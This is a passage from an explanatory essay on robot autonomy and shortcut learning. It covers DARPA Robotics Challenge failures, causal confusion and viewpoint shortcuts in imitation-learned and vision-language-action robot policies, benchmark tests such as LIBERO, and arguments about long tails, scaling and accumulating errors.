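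In *What Happened at the DARPA Robotics Challenge, and Why?*, Atkeson, Babu and colleagues collected the teams' own explanations of how their robots worked and why they failed. The software usually kept the robot balanced and planned its steps. After an operator marked an object, such as a valve, in the robot's camera image, many systems worked out its size and exact position. The robot then followed a plan written for that task, and most teams had only one plan per task. No robot could have carried out an instruction like "turn valve 204 counterclockwise" by finding the valve and adapting a suitable method.

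Operators also stepped in when the software's choices looked wrong. Ackerman and Guizzo had hoped to see teams press a single button to cross the rubble, but they watched operators specify exactly where the robot should put its feet. Some teams had automated longer sequences. Communications of the ACM reported that the MIT team had used separate commands at the trials to locate a drill, walk to the table and grab the drill, but later combined them into one. In Computerworld's *Separating science fact from science fiction*, Dennis Hong, whose team finished 13th, said that many teams used little autonomy because they lacked the time and money to develop it. Robots with human operators were also still faster.

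Many robots fell, and only one, the tracked robot CHIMP from Carnegie Mellon University, got up by itself. IHMC told Ackerman and Guizzo why its robot had fallen twice on the first day. On the rubble, a long step forward and down had bent its ankle to the limit. On the stairs, a bug had made the software treat a foot that was only half on a step as fully on it.

The other teams gave similarly mundane explanations. KAIST had trouble with a drill bit slightly longer than the one it had practised with. The robot from the Japanese team AIST-NEDO fell as it left the rough ground because its software's estimate of the ground level was off by four centimetres. Three teams, including IHMC, had bugs that extensive testing had not revealed. All six top teams also reported serious operator errors, each of which led to a fall, a reset, a long delay or a failed task.

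Atkeson and colleagues conclude that the robots' good performance and many of their failures came from the operators. The researchers relied on voluntary reports, and they belonged to a competing team that had deliberately worked slowly and had no falls, so they may have been inclined to blame haste. Operator errors and software bugs can spoil a run whatever the robot's design. The drill bit and the four centimetres are better evidence about hand-built routines, because in both cases a small change from the expected conditions caused trouble. Atkeson's team likewise had to adjust its own robot's well-tested settings at the contest.

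None of the robots held the stair railings, and none braced itself against anything except when getting out of the vehicle. Atkeson and colleagues remark that even drunk people use nearby supports. Using these supports would have made the tasks mechanically easier but harder to program, because every new contact changes the equations that the control software has to solve.

IHMC's robot fell again after finishing its second run, during a victory routine the team had programmed for the crowd. Popular Science's *The DARPA Robotics Challenge Was A Bust* explains that the previous day's falls had damaged the robot's hip, which made it lurch to one side as it walked in a circle. The operators were in a garage and could not hear the crowd yelling.

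### Changing the surroundings instead of the robot

In a factory, engineers can prevent most of these problems by changing the robot's surroundings. Where an arm welds car doors, for example, clamps hold every door in the same position, a fence keeps people out, and a sensor stops the line if a door is missing. The arm can then repeat recorded movements without recognising a door.

Outside the fence, the arm would face a long tail of mishaps, meaning very many kinds that are each rare but together common. If there were 1,000 kinds, each occurring once in 10,000 welds, the arm would encounter an average of one mishap every ten welds. If the clamps and the fence ruled out 990 of those kinds, it would encounter one every 1,000 welds with the same program. Repeating fixed movements would be a poor hack for welding in general, but it comes close to a general algorithm for the reduced task. The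 success of such arms therefore shows how well engineers can control a factory, but is little evidence of what the same routine could do elsewhere.

Controlled surroundings can also make a robot look more capable than it is. Brooks describes stage shows in which humanoid robots walk, climb stairs and seem to chat with people. About six operators usually control the robot from offstage, and the crew positions every prop to the millimetre. They repeatedly warned Brooks not to touch the staircases, because the robot would fail if one moved and would not detect the failure.

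Nobody could prepare the reactor buildings at Fukushima for robots. A week after the March 2011 tsunami, iRobot offered help and sent six tracked robots, which opened doors, measured radiation and sent back pictures of pressure gauges. Hand-built routines let them map their surroundings, plan paths, right themselves after falling and retrace their path if they lost contact with the operators. The operators decided where the robots went and whether to risk climbing a pile of debris, and gave detailed instructions for each unusual door handle. Satoshi Tadokoro, who sent his own robots there later that year, said the shutdown would have taken considerably longer without iRobot's machines. Operators were still using them when Rodney Brooks visited in April 2014, and he expected the clean-up to need robots for at least another thirty years.

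## Shortcuts in learned robot policies

At Fukushima and in the DARPA contest, human operators supplied much of the judgement that the robots lacked. Imitation learning turns such control into training data. An operator guides a robot through a task many times while a computer records the sensor readings and the operator's actions. A neural network then learns to reproduce those actions, so nobody has to write rules for door handles or drill bits. Roboticists call this network a policy, a term for anything that computes a robot's next action from what it senses.

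The simplest method, behavioural cloning, resembles the training of a language model. Each recorded moment provides an observation and the action the operator took, and training adjusts the network's weights to make that action more probable given the observation. This doesn't require the network to respond to the same things as the operator did, so a policy, like a language model, can learn a shortcut from any cue that happens to predict the right output.

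A vision-language-action model takes camera images and a written instruction as input. Its developers start with a network trained on pictures and text, mostly from the web, and train it further on robot demonstrations. *π0.5* (2025) describes a typical example, the company Physical Intelligence's model of the same name. Given an instruction such as "put away the dishes", the model first produces text naming a smaller step, such as "pick up the plate", and then a short series of movements for the arms, grippers, torso and wheels. It sets new targets for the motors 50 times a second, with no separate software for planning paths or detecting collisions. Developers hope that the web data will teach the model what words mean and what objects look like, so that the demonstrations only have to teach movement.

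### A brake light as the reason to brake

Suppose a network learns to drive from recordings of a human driver, and the camera picture includes a dashboard light that comes on as soon as the driver brakes. The light is on in almost every recorded moment of braking, so the network can match the recordings almost perfectly by braking only when the light is on. But on the road, the light comes on only if the network brakes, so the network will not brake for a pedestrian. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) uses this example to explain how a policy can mistake an effect of the driver's action for its cause. Covering the dashboard would improve the driving, even though the network would have less information.

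They produced the same effect in simple control tasks and video games by adding the demonstrator's previous action to each observation. Policies with this information needed many more demonstrations to match policies without it, or never matched them. In Pong, a policy with the information was better at predicting the demonstrator's moves in recordings kept back for testing, but worse at playing the game.

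Driving policies have shown the same pattern. De Haan and colleagues cite an experiment by Wang and others in the video game Grand Theft Auto V. A policy that received the car's recent path predicted held-out recordings better than one that did not. But when driving, it covered only about half the distance (145 against 269 in the study's units), needed 2.9 interventions instead of 1.3, and had 6.5 collisions instead of 3.4, although the collision counts varied widely. A car's recent path is useful to a driver, but it also reveals the previous action, which a policy can copy because in recordings it is usually a good guide to the next one. *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (2020) calls this the copycat problem and describes it as a widespread form of causal confusion.

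Small errors can also accumulate over many steps, but causal confusion is a separate problem, since a policy that brakes only when the brake light is on will fail to stop for the first pedestrian, before small errors can accumulate. Researchers generally cannot tell from recordings alone which cues are causes. An experimenter who switched the light on and off while watching the driver would soon see that it had no effect on the braking. De Haan and colleagues used this idea to train a network that could ignore any chosen set of cues. They then tried different sets, either by measuring how well the policy performed when it acted or by asking an expert about situations where the sets led to different actions. This worked in their tests, but they had added the misleading cue themselves.

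### A coke can instead of a spoon

General robot policies learn from much larger collections of demonstrations, in which nobody has listed the misleading cues. The largest open collection, Open X-Embodiment, has more than a million recordings from many separate projects. *Shortcut Learning in Generalist Robot Policies* (Xing, Luo and colleagues, 2025) tested three policies trained on it, using a simulator that reproduces scenes from two of its sub-datasets, Bridge and RT-1. When told to put a spoon on a towel, a task from Bridge, all three policies consistently went to pick up a coke can, a task found only in RT-1.

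Xing and colleagues attribute this to how the collection was assembled. Each project used its own rooms, camera positions and robots, and most sub-datasets contain fewer than ten tasks. Only 165 of the collection's 182,158 tasks appear in more than one sub-dataset. The look of a scene therefore identifies the sub-dataset and narrows down the task, so a policy can often predict the right movement without using the instruction. The researchers could not determine which visual details the three policies relied on.

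To measure how strongly such a collection links relevant and irrelevant factors, they use two quantities from information theory. Let *u* stand for what matters to the task, such as the instruction and the object's position, and *v* for what doesn't, such as the camera viewpoint. The entropy H of a factor measures its variety in bits. A factor with two equally common values has an entropy of 1 bit, and one with sixteen has 4 bits. The mutual information I(*u*, *v*) is the number of bits that knowing one factor reveals about the other. Their measure is

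2 × I(*u*, *v*) / (H(*u*) + H(*v*)),

which is 0 if the factors are independent and 1 if each determines the other.

Consider two sub-datasets of equal size that have no tasks or viewpoints in common, and suppose that within each one, every task is equally likely from every viewpoint. Knowing the viewpoint then reveals which sub-dataset a recording comes from and nothing else, so I(*u*, *v*) is 1 bit. The entropy H(*u*) is the average of the two sub-datasets' own entropies plus 1 bit for the choice between them, and the same holds for H(*v*). If C is the sum of the four separate entropies (*u* and *v* in each sub-dataset), H(*u*) + H(*v*) is C/2 + 2. The measure becomes

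2 / (C/2 + 2) = 4 / (C + 4).

If each sub-dataset has one task and one viewpoint, C is 0 and the measure is 1. If each has two equally common tasks and two equally common viewpoints, C is 4 and the measure is 0.5. With sixteen of each, again equally common, C is 16 and the measure is 0.2.

More variety within the sub-datasets makes the shortcut less useful but doesn't remove it, because the mutual information between viewpoint and task is still 1 bit. In the last example, knowing the viewpoint still narrows the possible tasks from 32 to 16. Removing the link requires sub-datasets that share tasks or viewpoints.

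Xing and colleagues also give an upper bound for sub-datasets that overlap, which falls to zero when every task and viewpoint appears in both. The bound can't hold in general. Suppose one task and one viewpoint each account for 99% of the first sub-dataset and 1% of the second, and another task and viewpoint have the opposite shares. Every task and viewpoint then appears in both, but the viewpoint still predicts the task about 98% of the time. To prevent this, the shared tasks and viewpoints also have to be reasonably common in both sub-datasets.

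### Breaking the link between viewpoint and task

Xing and colleagues ran controlled tests in LIBERO, a simulated benchmark in which a robot arm carries out written instructions. The arm had to move a bowl from one of ten places to a red plate. The training data paired one range of camera angles with one set of bowl positions and a second range with another set, and the tests swapped the pairings. They tested MiniVLA, π0 (the predecessor of π0.5) and Diffusion Policy, which uses images but no instructions.

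When the viewpoints within each half of the data varied too little, or the two halves were too far apart, the policies followed the viewpoint and never succeeded on the swapped pairings. Widening the range of viewpoints in each half, or bringing the two ranges closer together, raised the success rates of all three policies above zero. π0 followed the viewpoint even though it had already been trained on large robot datasets. More bowl positions helped the two policies that used language, but not Diffusion Policy.

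More varied data can also make a policy perform worse. In one test, the researchers increased the number of viewpoints from two to ten by giving each task its own, so each viewpoint identified a single task. MiniVLA's success on unfamiliar pairings then fell to zero.

The researchers repeated the test on a real robot arm with two cameras. π0 learned to put a tissue bag on a plate from 20 demonstrations filmed by the left camera, and a snack bag from 20 filmed by the right. Both bags were on the table each time. In the tests, the robot received each instruction with images from the camera that had not filmed that task. People watched the videos and scored each attempt 1 if the robot clearly went for the wrong bag, 0.5 if the attempt was ambiguous, and 0 if the robot tried to follow the instruction.

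| Training data | Average shortcut score | Success with cameras swapped |
|---|---|---|
| Original demonstrations | 0.6 | 20% |
| With a third object filmed by both cameras | 0 | 75% |
| With artificial images from the other viewpoint | 0.15 | 55% |

The third object linked the two sets. The policy learned nothing about tissue or snack bags from it, but adding it made the camera a less reliable cue to the task. With only 10 trials per condition, the difference between 75% and 55% could easily be chance, but the improvement from 20% to 75% is less likely to be.

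The artificial images are a form of data augmentation, which creates new training examples by altering existing ones. In another experiment, a program cut bananas and watermelons out of the training images and swapped them, so that neither fruit always appeared with the same background and camera. This reduced the shortcut score on the real robot from 0.8 to about 0.25. However, the experimenters knew which correlation to break, and they have not tried these methods on all of Open X-Embodiment.

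### LIBERO with altered scenes

Developers often use LIBERO to compare policies, but its ordinary test is a poor measure of how they handle new situations. *APT* (2026) points out that training and testing use the same tasks, objects and instruction templates. In *LIBERO-PRO*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) altered the scenes and instructions to see how much of their usual score policies would keep. They tested OpenVLA, π0 and π0.5, with 50 attempts at each task.

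OpenVLA, π0 and π0.5 scored above 90% on the standard test, but their success rates often fell to 0% when objects changed places or the task changed slightly. OpenVLA and π0 always failed when an object was more than 0.2 simulator units from its usual position, and π0.5 always failed beyond roughly 0.4. In one group of tasks, π0.5 still succeeded 38% of the time when object positions changed, while the other two never succeeded.

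Individual failures suggest what the policies had learned. When told to pick up the salad dressing, a policy picked up a can of alphabet soup that the researchers had put in the bottle's place. When they removed the bottle and left the spot empty, the arm closed its gripper on air. A policy could place a bowl on a stove and turn on the stove as separate tasks, but it failed when given a single instruction to do both.

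Zhou and colleagues also replaced the instruction with "xxx" and saw nearly the same movements. This is weaker evidence than the soup result, where the instruction named something else. The string "xxx" has no correct response, and reaching for the usual object is a reasonable guess.

Some changes reduce performance less. LIBERO-Plus, another altered version of the benchmark, varies the camera position, lighting, background, image noise, instruction wording, object layout and the robot's starting position. *Decoupling the Declarative from the Procedural in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) reports overall scores on these variations of 84.6% for π0.5 and 71.4% for OpenVLA-OFT, a later version of OpenVLA. Policies seem to cope much better with a change of lighting than with an exchange of objects. The usual movement still works under different lighting, but when two objects have swapped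 places, the policy has to use the instruction to find the right one.

### Visual cues that displace the instruction

Models trained on the same biased data can differ greatly in how often they take shortcuts. In *When Listening Becomes Easier*, Gerigk, Aspuru-Takata and colleagues (2026) trained several models on two LIBERO tasks, each filmed from its own viewpoint, and then swapped the viewpoints. The shortcut rate is the share of swapped tests in which the gripper went to the place that matched the viewpoint instead of the instruction. It was 99% for π0 and 100% for π0.5, but 0% for SmolVLA, a much smaller model.

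However, SmolVLA completed only 10% of the swapped tests. A policy that avoids a shortcut can fail anyway, because the robot still has to aim and grasp correctly from an unfamiliar viewpoint.

Shortcuts depend on the model as well as the data. To find where the shortcut arose, Gerigk and colleagues blocked information from the image or the instruction at different layers of three models. In the early layers, visual information moved the planned action towards the misleading cue. Information from the instruction largely corrected this in SmolVLA's later layers, but in π0 the correction was weak or absent. Replacing SmolVLA's vision-language network generally made it worse, even when the replacement scored higher on general benchmarks.

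They then developed a correction called task scrubbing. During training, an added classifier is trained to identify the task from the model's representation of the images, while the visual part of the model learns to make the classifier fail. This keeps changing the visual representation, so the instruction becomes a more stable indicator of the task. Each result below is an average over three training runs.

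| Model | Shortcut rate | Success, viewpoints swapped | Success, familiar viewpoints |
|---|---|---|---|
| SmolVLA | 0% → 0% | 10% → 73% | 62% → 74% |
| MiniVLA | 100% → 0% | 0% → 26% | 50% → 44% |
| π0 | 99% → 0% | 0% → 48% | 70% → 69% |
| π0.5 | 100% → 28% | 0% → 28% | 66% → 45% |

For π0.5, task scrubbing worked in two of the three runs, but in the third the shortcut rate was still about 90%. After training, simple probes could still identify the task from the models' visual representations, so task scrubbing had mostly changed which information determined the action, without erasing the cue.

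A real two-armed robot was instructed to put a cup on the left or the right. In training, the purple cup always went to the left with a blue towel in the background, and the green cup always went to the right without a towel. In every test that swapped these pairings, a SmolVLA variant followed the cues instead of the instruction. With task scrubbing, it followed the instruction and succeeded every time, and the standard SmolVLA's success rate rose from 47.5% to 92.5%. The team ran 20 trials for each combination but trained each model only once.

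Each of these experiments involved only two tasks. Gerigk and colleagues also chose the strength of the correction based on results from swapped scenes, which a developer could do only if they already suspected the cue. They acknowledge that nobody yet has a reliable way to choose the strength from familiar scenes alone.

### Elapsed time instead of events

Some tasks require a robot to remember what it has done. If it has to pick up and place a cube three times before pressing a button, the scene looks much the same before the second pick as before the third. Zhang and An (2026), in *Is Your Robot's Memory Just a Clock?*, studied a version of π0.5 that handles such tasks by storing 32 timestamped camera frames, spaced evenly over the time since it started. In simulation, it succeeded in 47 of 50 attempts at pick-and-place tasks like the one above, and in 44 of 50 attempts at carrying a cube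 back and forth a given number of times.

The researchers then made the robot pause twice for five seconds. Nothing in the scene changed during the pauses, but successes fell to 16 and 10. Nearly all the failures happened because the robot pressed the button too early. In the picking task, all 16 successes came in attempts that required only one pick, where the first opportunity to press the button is also the right one.

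The interruption itself did not cause the failures. When Zhang and An kept the same pauses out of the robot's memory, successes returned to within three of the original numbers. They also ran a test without pauses, changing only the time stamps. When the clock ran 1.5 times too fast, successes at picking fell from 47 to 18, and every failure was an early press. When it ran at half speed, the robot made extra picks.

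Time was a good cue in the demonstrations because they proceeded at a steady pace with almost no idle periods. Elapsed time alone predicted the number of completed picks correctly 89% of the time. Using a timer to count is a heuristic hack, and like relying on the brake light, it fails when the robot encounters a situation that was not in the demonstrations.

Removing the time stamps and retraining did not solve the problem. Pauses still reduced successes to 21 and 14 because their frames took up places in the memory. Adding pauses to the training data didn't remove the failure either, and it made the policy worse at counting without pauses. Collapsing periods in which the world returned to an earlier state into a single frame worked better, recovering at least half of the lost successes. However, this method relied on information from the simulator that a real robot would have to work out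 from its sensors. All the pauses were scripted, so the results don't show how often this failure would occur in practice.

### New homes and new tasks

Researchers can test whether such policies have reached a plateau by adding more varied data and checking whether results on unfamiliar cases keep improving. Physical Intelligence did this with π0.5, whose training data included about 400 hours of demonstrations by mobile robots in roughly 100 homes, recordings from other robots, and web data.

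The team first tested π0.5 in three real homes that were not in its training data. The robots had to put items in a drawer, laundry in a basket and dishes in a sink, with 10 trials per task. Many tasks took two to five minutes and involved several objects. The score was roughly the share of steps completed, so putting half the dishes in the sink counted as about 50%. *π0.5* reports that the robots consistently succeeded at a variety of tasks in each home.

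In a second experiment, the team trained versions of the model on mobile-robot data from 3, 12, 22, 53, 82 and 104 locations and tested them in mock homes that none had encountered. Every version received the same number of distinct training samples at this stage, so more data alone could not explain a better result. Average performance on four household tasks generally improved with the number of locations. The version trained on 104 locations did about as well as a control model whose training had included the test homes.

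For these tasks, training in a variety of homes had closed most of the gap between familiar and unfamiliar homes. The control model's remaining failures must have had other causes, so adding more homes might not remove them. Varied locations were also not enough on their own, since models trained only on the mobile-robot data, without data from other robots or the web, did much worse, even when the mobile-robot data came from the test homes.

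In *π0.7*, Ai, Amin and colleagues (2026) test a later model from the same company on new tasks as well as new places. They acknowledge that earlier vision-language-action models could not solve new tasks and often struggled even with instructions from their training. They trained π0.7 on a wider mixture of data, including videos of people and recordings of robots' failed attempts. They labelled the robot data with how fast and how well the robot had performed and where it had made mistakes, so that the model would not average good and bad attempts. For some of the training, they also gave the model an image of how the scene should look a little later.

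In the company's own tests, π0.7 operated an espresso machine about as well as much more specialised models, without extra training for that task. It also folded a T-shirt using a type of robot for which its training data included no laundry folding, about as well as expert human operators did on their first attempts with that robot. More varied data improved the model when the training included the detailed labels. These results are evidence that learned policies have not plateaued at the level of earlier ones.

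Some demonstrations involved human help. In one, a person coached the robot through loading a sweet potato into an air fryer, one instruction at a time. The team then used a record of the coaching to train the part of the system that chooses the steps, after which the robot did the task on its own. The coached attempt is evidence that π0.7 can combine movements in new ways. The later attempt is weaker evidence that it can handle new tasks, because by then the system had learned from examples of this one.

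Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Correcting Where, Preserving How*, tested several general policies on new combinations of familiar elements. They took tasks from LIBERO and changed one thing at a time, such as the object to move, its destination or the surrounding scene. For each policy, they ran 500 simulated trials of the original tasks and 800 of the altered ones, including some with a new object.

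| Policy | Original tasks | Altered tasks |
|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | 94.0% | 39.0% |
| X-VLA | 97.6% | 20.6% |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 97.6% | 14.0% |
| GR00T N1.7 | 94.6% | 13.0% |
| π0 | 86.0% | 8.5% |

X-VLA and OpenVLA-OFT scored slightly higher than π0.5 on the original tasks, but π0.5 was clearly best on the altered ones. Its success rate ranged from 25.0% (changed target object) to 49.5% (new object). When the scene changed, π0.5 succeeded in 41.0% of trials, while GR00T N1.7 and X-VLA, both from 2026, never succeeded. Newer policies therefore do not necessarily depend less on familiar scenes.

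These figures are consistent with Physical Intelligence's results in homes. The policies tested on LIBERO had learned its tasks from a narrow set of scenes, while π0.5 learned its household tasks in about a hundred homes. How well the same design generalises can therefore depend on how varied its training was. But the company ran the home tests itself, on a few kinds of chore. An outside team would have to repeat them with its own choice of homes and tasks to show how far the improvement extends.

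Zhang and colleagues also found that many failures occurred because the robot went to the wrong place rather than because it couldn't grasp. They added a program that locates the object named in the instruction, moves the gripper to a suitable position near it, and then hands control to the unchanged policy. This raised success rates on altered tasks by up to 56.8 percentage points in simulation and 75 points on a real robot. The program requires the objects' locations and follows hand-written rules with limits taken from the demonstrations.

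## Whether adding more shortcuts must stop short

Zhang and colleagues successfully added a hand-written program to learned robot policies, which might encourage engineers to keep adding such shortcuts until robots can do whatever people do. Critics have given five main reasons to expect this approach to fall short: the size of the table a machine would need, the number of rare cases, the build-up of errors, interference between parts, and the habit of treating an early success as a step towards general intelligence.

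### Tables too large to build

Levesque's table for adding twenty ten-digit numbers would need 10²⁰⁰ entries, so a person who gets such sums right must be doing something other than looking them up. Levesque also considers a device that stores only the sums of all 10²⁰ pairs of ten-digit numbers, which the person uses to add each number on the list to a running total, with some extra steps for carrying. He argues that this is still addition, in base 10¹⁰ instead of base 10. The person breaks the problem into small pieces, looks them up and combines the results, and the same method would work for a list of any length. He concludes that anyone who reliably produces such sums is adding, however odd the method. Conversation is far more complex than addition, so he finds it even harder to believe that a trick could produce it.

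The size of the table rules out pure look-up, but still allows for rules that each cover many inputs and are sometimes wrong. In *AI-rithmetic*, Bie, Dick and colleagues (2026) found what seems to be an example. They asked six language models, including GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, to add two random numbers of equal length, with 100 problems for every length from 1 to 100 digits. Most of the models already made noticeable mistakes at 20 digits, and accuracy fell well below 100% for all of them as the numbers got longer. There are about 8 × 10³⁹ pairs of 20-digit numbers, so the right answers can't have come from a table. The models must have used an unreliable procedure, and Levesque's choice between a table and real addition leaves out that possibility.

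Conversation is more complex than addition, but a trick also has more ways to succeed at it. A sum has only one correct total, whereas a remark about a boat trip has many acceptable replies, and a rule that finds one of them most of the time may be good enough.

The forum post *Artificial Addition* mocks people who collect answers instead of looking for a procedure. It imagines experts trying to make calculators add by storing arithmetical facts one by one, and expecting to take at least a century to match a twelve-year-old. The joke depends on addition having a short procedure. Nobody knows whether conversation or housework has one, and if they don't, a very large number of partial rules may be the only way to do them.

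### The long tail of rare cases

Suppose that a task has a billion kinds of case, that the k-th commonest kind has a frequency proportional to 1/k, and that each rule handles one kind. Word frequencies in ordinary text roughly follow this pattern. If programmers write rules for the n commonest kinds, the share of cases they cover is

H(n) / H(10⁹), where H(n) = 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/n ≈ ln n + 0.58.

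| Rules | Share of cases covered |
|---|---|
| 1,000 | 35% |
| 10,000 | 46% |
| 100,000 | 57% |
| 1 million | 68% |
| 10 million | 78% |
| 100 million | 89% |
| 340 million | 95% |

Each tenfold increase in rules adds about 11 percentage points, so coverage grows slowly without a ceiling. In practice, though, the people writing the rules would see a plateau, because rules take so much work to write. A thousand programmers who each wrote 20 rules a day would produce about 5 million rules a year. Coverage would be 75% after one year and 78% after two. The tenth year would add only half a percentage point, and reaching 95% would take nearly 70 years.

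A trained network can learn rules from examples, so a programmer doesn't have to write each one. The long-tail argument is therefore much weaker against learned shortcuts, provided the training data contain enough examples of the rare cases.

### The quantization model

When developers enlarge a language model, its average loss usually falls smoothly, although particular abilities may appear suddenly. *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling* (Michaud, Liu and colleagues, 2023) explains both facts by supposing that a network learns separate pieces of knowledge or skill, called quanta. A quantum might retrieve one fact or carry out a small algorithm. The network either has a given quantum or doesn't, and it learns the most frequently used ones first. Each quantum is learned suddenly, but the average loss falls smoothly because it reflects a great many of them.

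In the simplest version, each case depends on one quantum, and the k-th most used quantum is needed in a share of cases proportional to k^−(α+1), where α is a positive number. Let the loss on a case be b before the network learns the relevant quantum and a afterwards. The average loss of a network that has learned the first n quanta is then

a + (b − a) × (share of cases that need a later quantum) ≈ a + constant × n^−α.

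If every quantum needs the same number of parameters, n grows in proportion to network size, so the loss above the floor a falls as network size to the power −α. If training data is the limit instead, and a network needs a fixed number of examples to learn each quantum, n grows only as the amount of data to the power 1/(α + 1), because each further quantum is rarer than the last.

Michaud and colleagues tested the idea on 500 artificial tasks. In each task, the network received a string of 100 ones and zeros and had to determine whether three particular positions contained an odd number of ones. Some tasks appeared in training far more often than others. The networks learned individual tasks abruptly, roughly from most to least frequent, while the average loss fell smoothly.

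The evidence from real language models is weaker. In six of seven Pythia models, loss fell with size as the theory predicts, with an exponent α of about 0.083, but the largest model did not fit the trend. Michaud and colleagues then grouped 10,000 of the smallest model's predictions by how they depended on its weights, hoping that each group would correspond to one quantum. Group size fell with rank with an exponent of about −1.24, compared with a predicted −1.08. They put the uncertainty at 0.2 or more, so the match is loose. Most predictions also improved at several model sizes instead of jumping at one. Several quanta may have contributed to each prediction, but the researchers acknowledge that learning may just be gradual.

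With α at 0.083, ten times as many parameters reduce the loss by about 17%, and halving the loss takes about 4,200 times as many. If each case needed just one quantum, a thousand quanta would cover about 46% of cases, a million about 70% and a billion about 83%. Learning therefore allows tenfold increases that no team of programmers could manage, but it doesn't get rid of the long tail.

However, better coverage can also come from general algorithms. A quantum can be such an algorithm, and one for addition would cover any number of sums. A falling loss is therefore poor evidence that shortcuts alone keep improving a model.

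Learning also depends on a supply of new examples. *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (2026) applies the same theory to models that train on a limited body of text several times, and points out that repetition does not create new rare skills. According to *Physics of Skill Learning* (2025), the theory predicts the effect of model size well but usually underestimates how fast loss falls with more training steps.

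### Whether new skills build on old ones

The quantization model treats quanta as independent, but one skill can make another easier to learn. In *Neural Dynamics as the Composition of Quantized Units*, Minniti, Kulanthaivelu and Sproat (2026) give the example of a network that has to compute x⁸. Learning this directly may be hard, but a network that can already square a number only has to square three times. In their theory, a network tends to learn a skill earlier if many examples require it, and later if it is hard to learn given what the network already knows.

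One experiment trained a network on small logic tasks, some of which (the children) could be built from the answers to others (the parents). When child tasks appeared 1.1 times as often as parent tasks in the training data, the network learned the parents first, which suggests that it built on them. When the same child tasks appeared five times as often, it learned most of the children first, which suggests that it used separate shortcuts. More data can therefore lead to either separate shortcuts or skills that build on one another, depending on how often each task appears.

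In another experiment, Minniti and colleagues used only 300 examples to train networks to write numbers in words. A network trained on the answers alone got 84.9% of a broad test right, but only 61.7% of numbers with zeros in the middle, such as 3002. The researchers then wrote a short program for the task, trained a second network to follow its structure, and used that network's intermediate results as extra training targets for an ordinary one. This raised the scores to 94.7% and 89.0%. A suitable structure thus brought much of the improvement that would otherwise have required more examples of a rare case. Writing the program required knowing the procedure for naming numbers, though, and Minniti and colleagues haven't yet tested their theory on large language models.

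### Errors that accumulate

If a system gets each step of a task right 99% of the time, and one mistake spoils the result, it has an 82% chance (0.99²⁰) of completing 20 steps and a 37% chance of completing 100. A shortcut that seems nearly perfect when tested on single steps can therefore fail most of the time on long tasks.

Imitation learning can be worse still. A robot that makes a mistake may end up in a situation that no demonstration covered, where it is more likely to make another. *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning* (Ross and Bagnell, 2010) showed that the bound on the resulting loss grows with the square of the task's length. Suppose that a robot makes a mistake once in 10,000 steps while it stays in familiar situations, and that after its first mistake every later step goes wrong. It will then average about 0.5 mistakes in a task of 100 steps and about 2 in a task of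 200. Doubling the length roughly quadruples the number of mistakes, whereas it would only double them if they didn't affect later steps. This is a worst case, since many robots drift slightly off course and still finish the task.

Bie and colleagues found some evidence that errors accumulate in long sums. Many of the models' mistakes were carrying a one when a column's digits added up to 9, or not carrying one when they added up to 10. If a model gets each such column wrong with probability p, independently of the others, it solves a sum containing n such columns with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. At a p of 4.5%, it would solve half of all sums with 15 such columns and a quarter of those with 30. For sums with 15 of these columns, the researchers recorded how many each model got right before its first carrying mistake. The results were often close to the formula's predictions.

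The formula does not explain the other common mistake, in which a model shifted one of the numbers sideways before adding. This mistake accounted for most of the errors by GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. GPT-5 did better on numbers whose length was a multiple of three, so its accuracy did not simply fall with each extra digit. This is probably because it reads digits in groups of three and misaligns the numbers when one or two digits are left over.

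The figures of 82% and 37% assume that the steps fail independently and that nobody repairs a failure. Neither assumption holds for a system that notices its mistakes, because its next step depends on what went wrong before. If a check catches and corrects nine out of ten mistakes, the error rate falls from 1% per step to 0.1%, and the chance of completing 100 steps rises from 37% to 90%. Bie and colleagues also tested a version of Gemini 2.5 Pro that could run code. It usually did the sum with a short program and made far fewer mistakes. Most of those happened when it failed to use the program or copied the result wrongly.

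Robots can also learn to recover from their mistakes. Ross and Bagnell proposed training a policy over several rounds in which it acts for itself, so that its training includes situations caused by its own mistakes. If an expert shows the right action in those situations, the total error can, for suitable tasks, grow only in proportion to the task's length.

A check helps only if it catches the mistakes that the original method makes. A model that recommends walking to the car wash because it is close may approve that advice for the same reason when it checks its answer. In the study of such questions, asking models to reason step by step made almost no difference. The argument from accumulating errors is therefore strong against systems that never check their answers or that check them using the same shortcut. It doesn't apply to a system with an independent way of checking, such as a calculator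 for sums or a camera that shows whether the cup is still in the gripper.

### Parts that interfere

Adding a module to a system can disrupt the modules already there. A system with 100 modules has 100 × 99 / 2 = 4,950 pairs that might interfere with each other, and one with 200 has 19,900. If engineers had to check every pair by hand, doubling the number of modules would about quadruple their work.

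Thórisson (2009), in *From Constructionist to Constructivist A.I.*, made a related case against AI systems that programmers assemble by hand. He drew on his work on two systems, one that let Honda's humanoid robot ASIMO play board games with children and an artificial radio host that learned not to interrupt people. He wrote that removing any piece of these systems broke the whole. Some of his group's systems had more than 80 modules. Because the modules depended on one another's data formats, a system could not reorganise itself as it learned. He also thought that general intelligence requires abilities that involve the whole system, such as directing attention or drawing analogies between subjects, which programmers can't easily add as one more module.

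Thórisson's group spent a decade on better methods, which let it extend such systems to millions of lines of code, but he judged the improvement over standard methods to be linear at best. He acknowledged that critics might object to drawing general conclusions from two examples. Counting every pair of modules also exaggerates the problem, since programmers can limit the connections. If each of 100 modules exchanged messages with five others, there would be 250 links to check, and 500 for 200 modules. But a robot's modules share a body, so the module that reaches for a cup can disturb the one that keeps the robot balanced, even if the two exchange no messages.

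Joint training avoids most of this manual work by adjusting all parts of a network together to do well on the whole task. *A Survey of Behavior Learning Applications in Robotics* (Fabisch, Petzoldt and colleagues, 2019) describes an early success in which a single network converted camera images directly into forces for the joints of a robot arm. The arm learned to hang up a coat hanger, put a block into a shape-sorting toy, fit the claw of a toy hammer under a nail and screw a cap on a bottle. The researchers first taught the visual part of the network to locate the objects involved, so the training was not entirely joint. The robot also learned each behaviour separately, in three to four hours, so the experiment did not show that many behaviours could share one network. Later models such as π0.5 do combine many household tasks.

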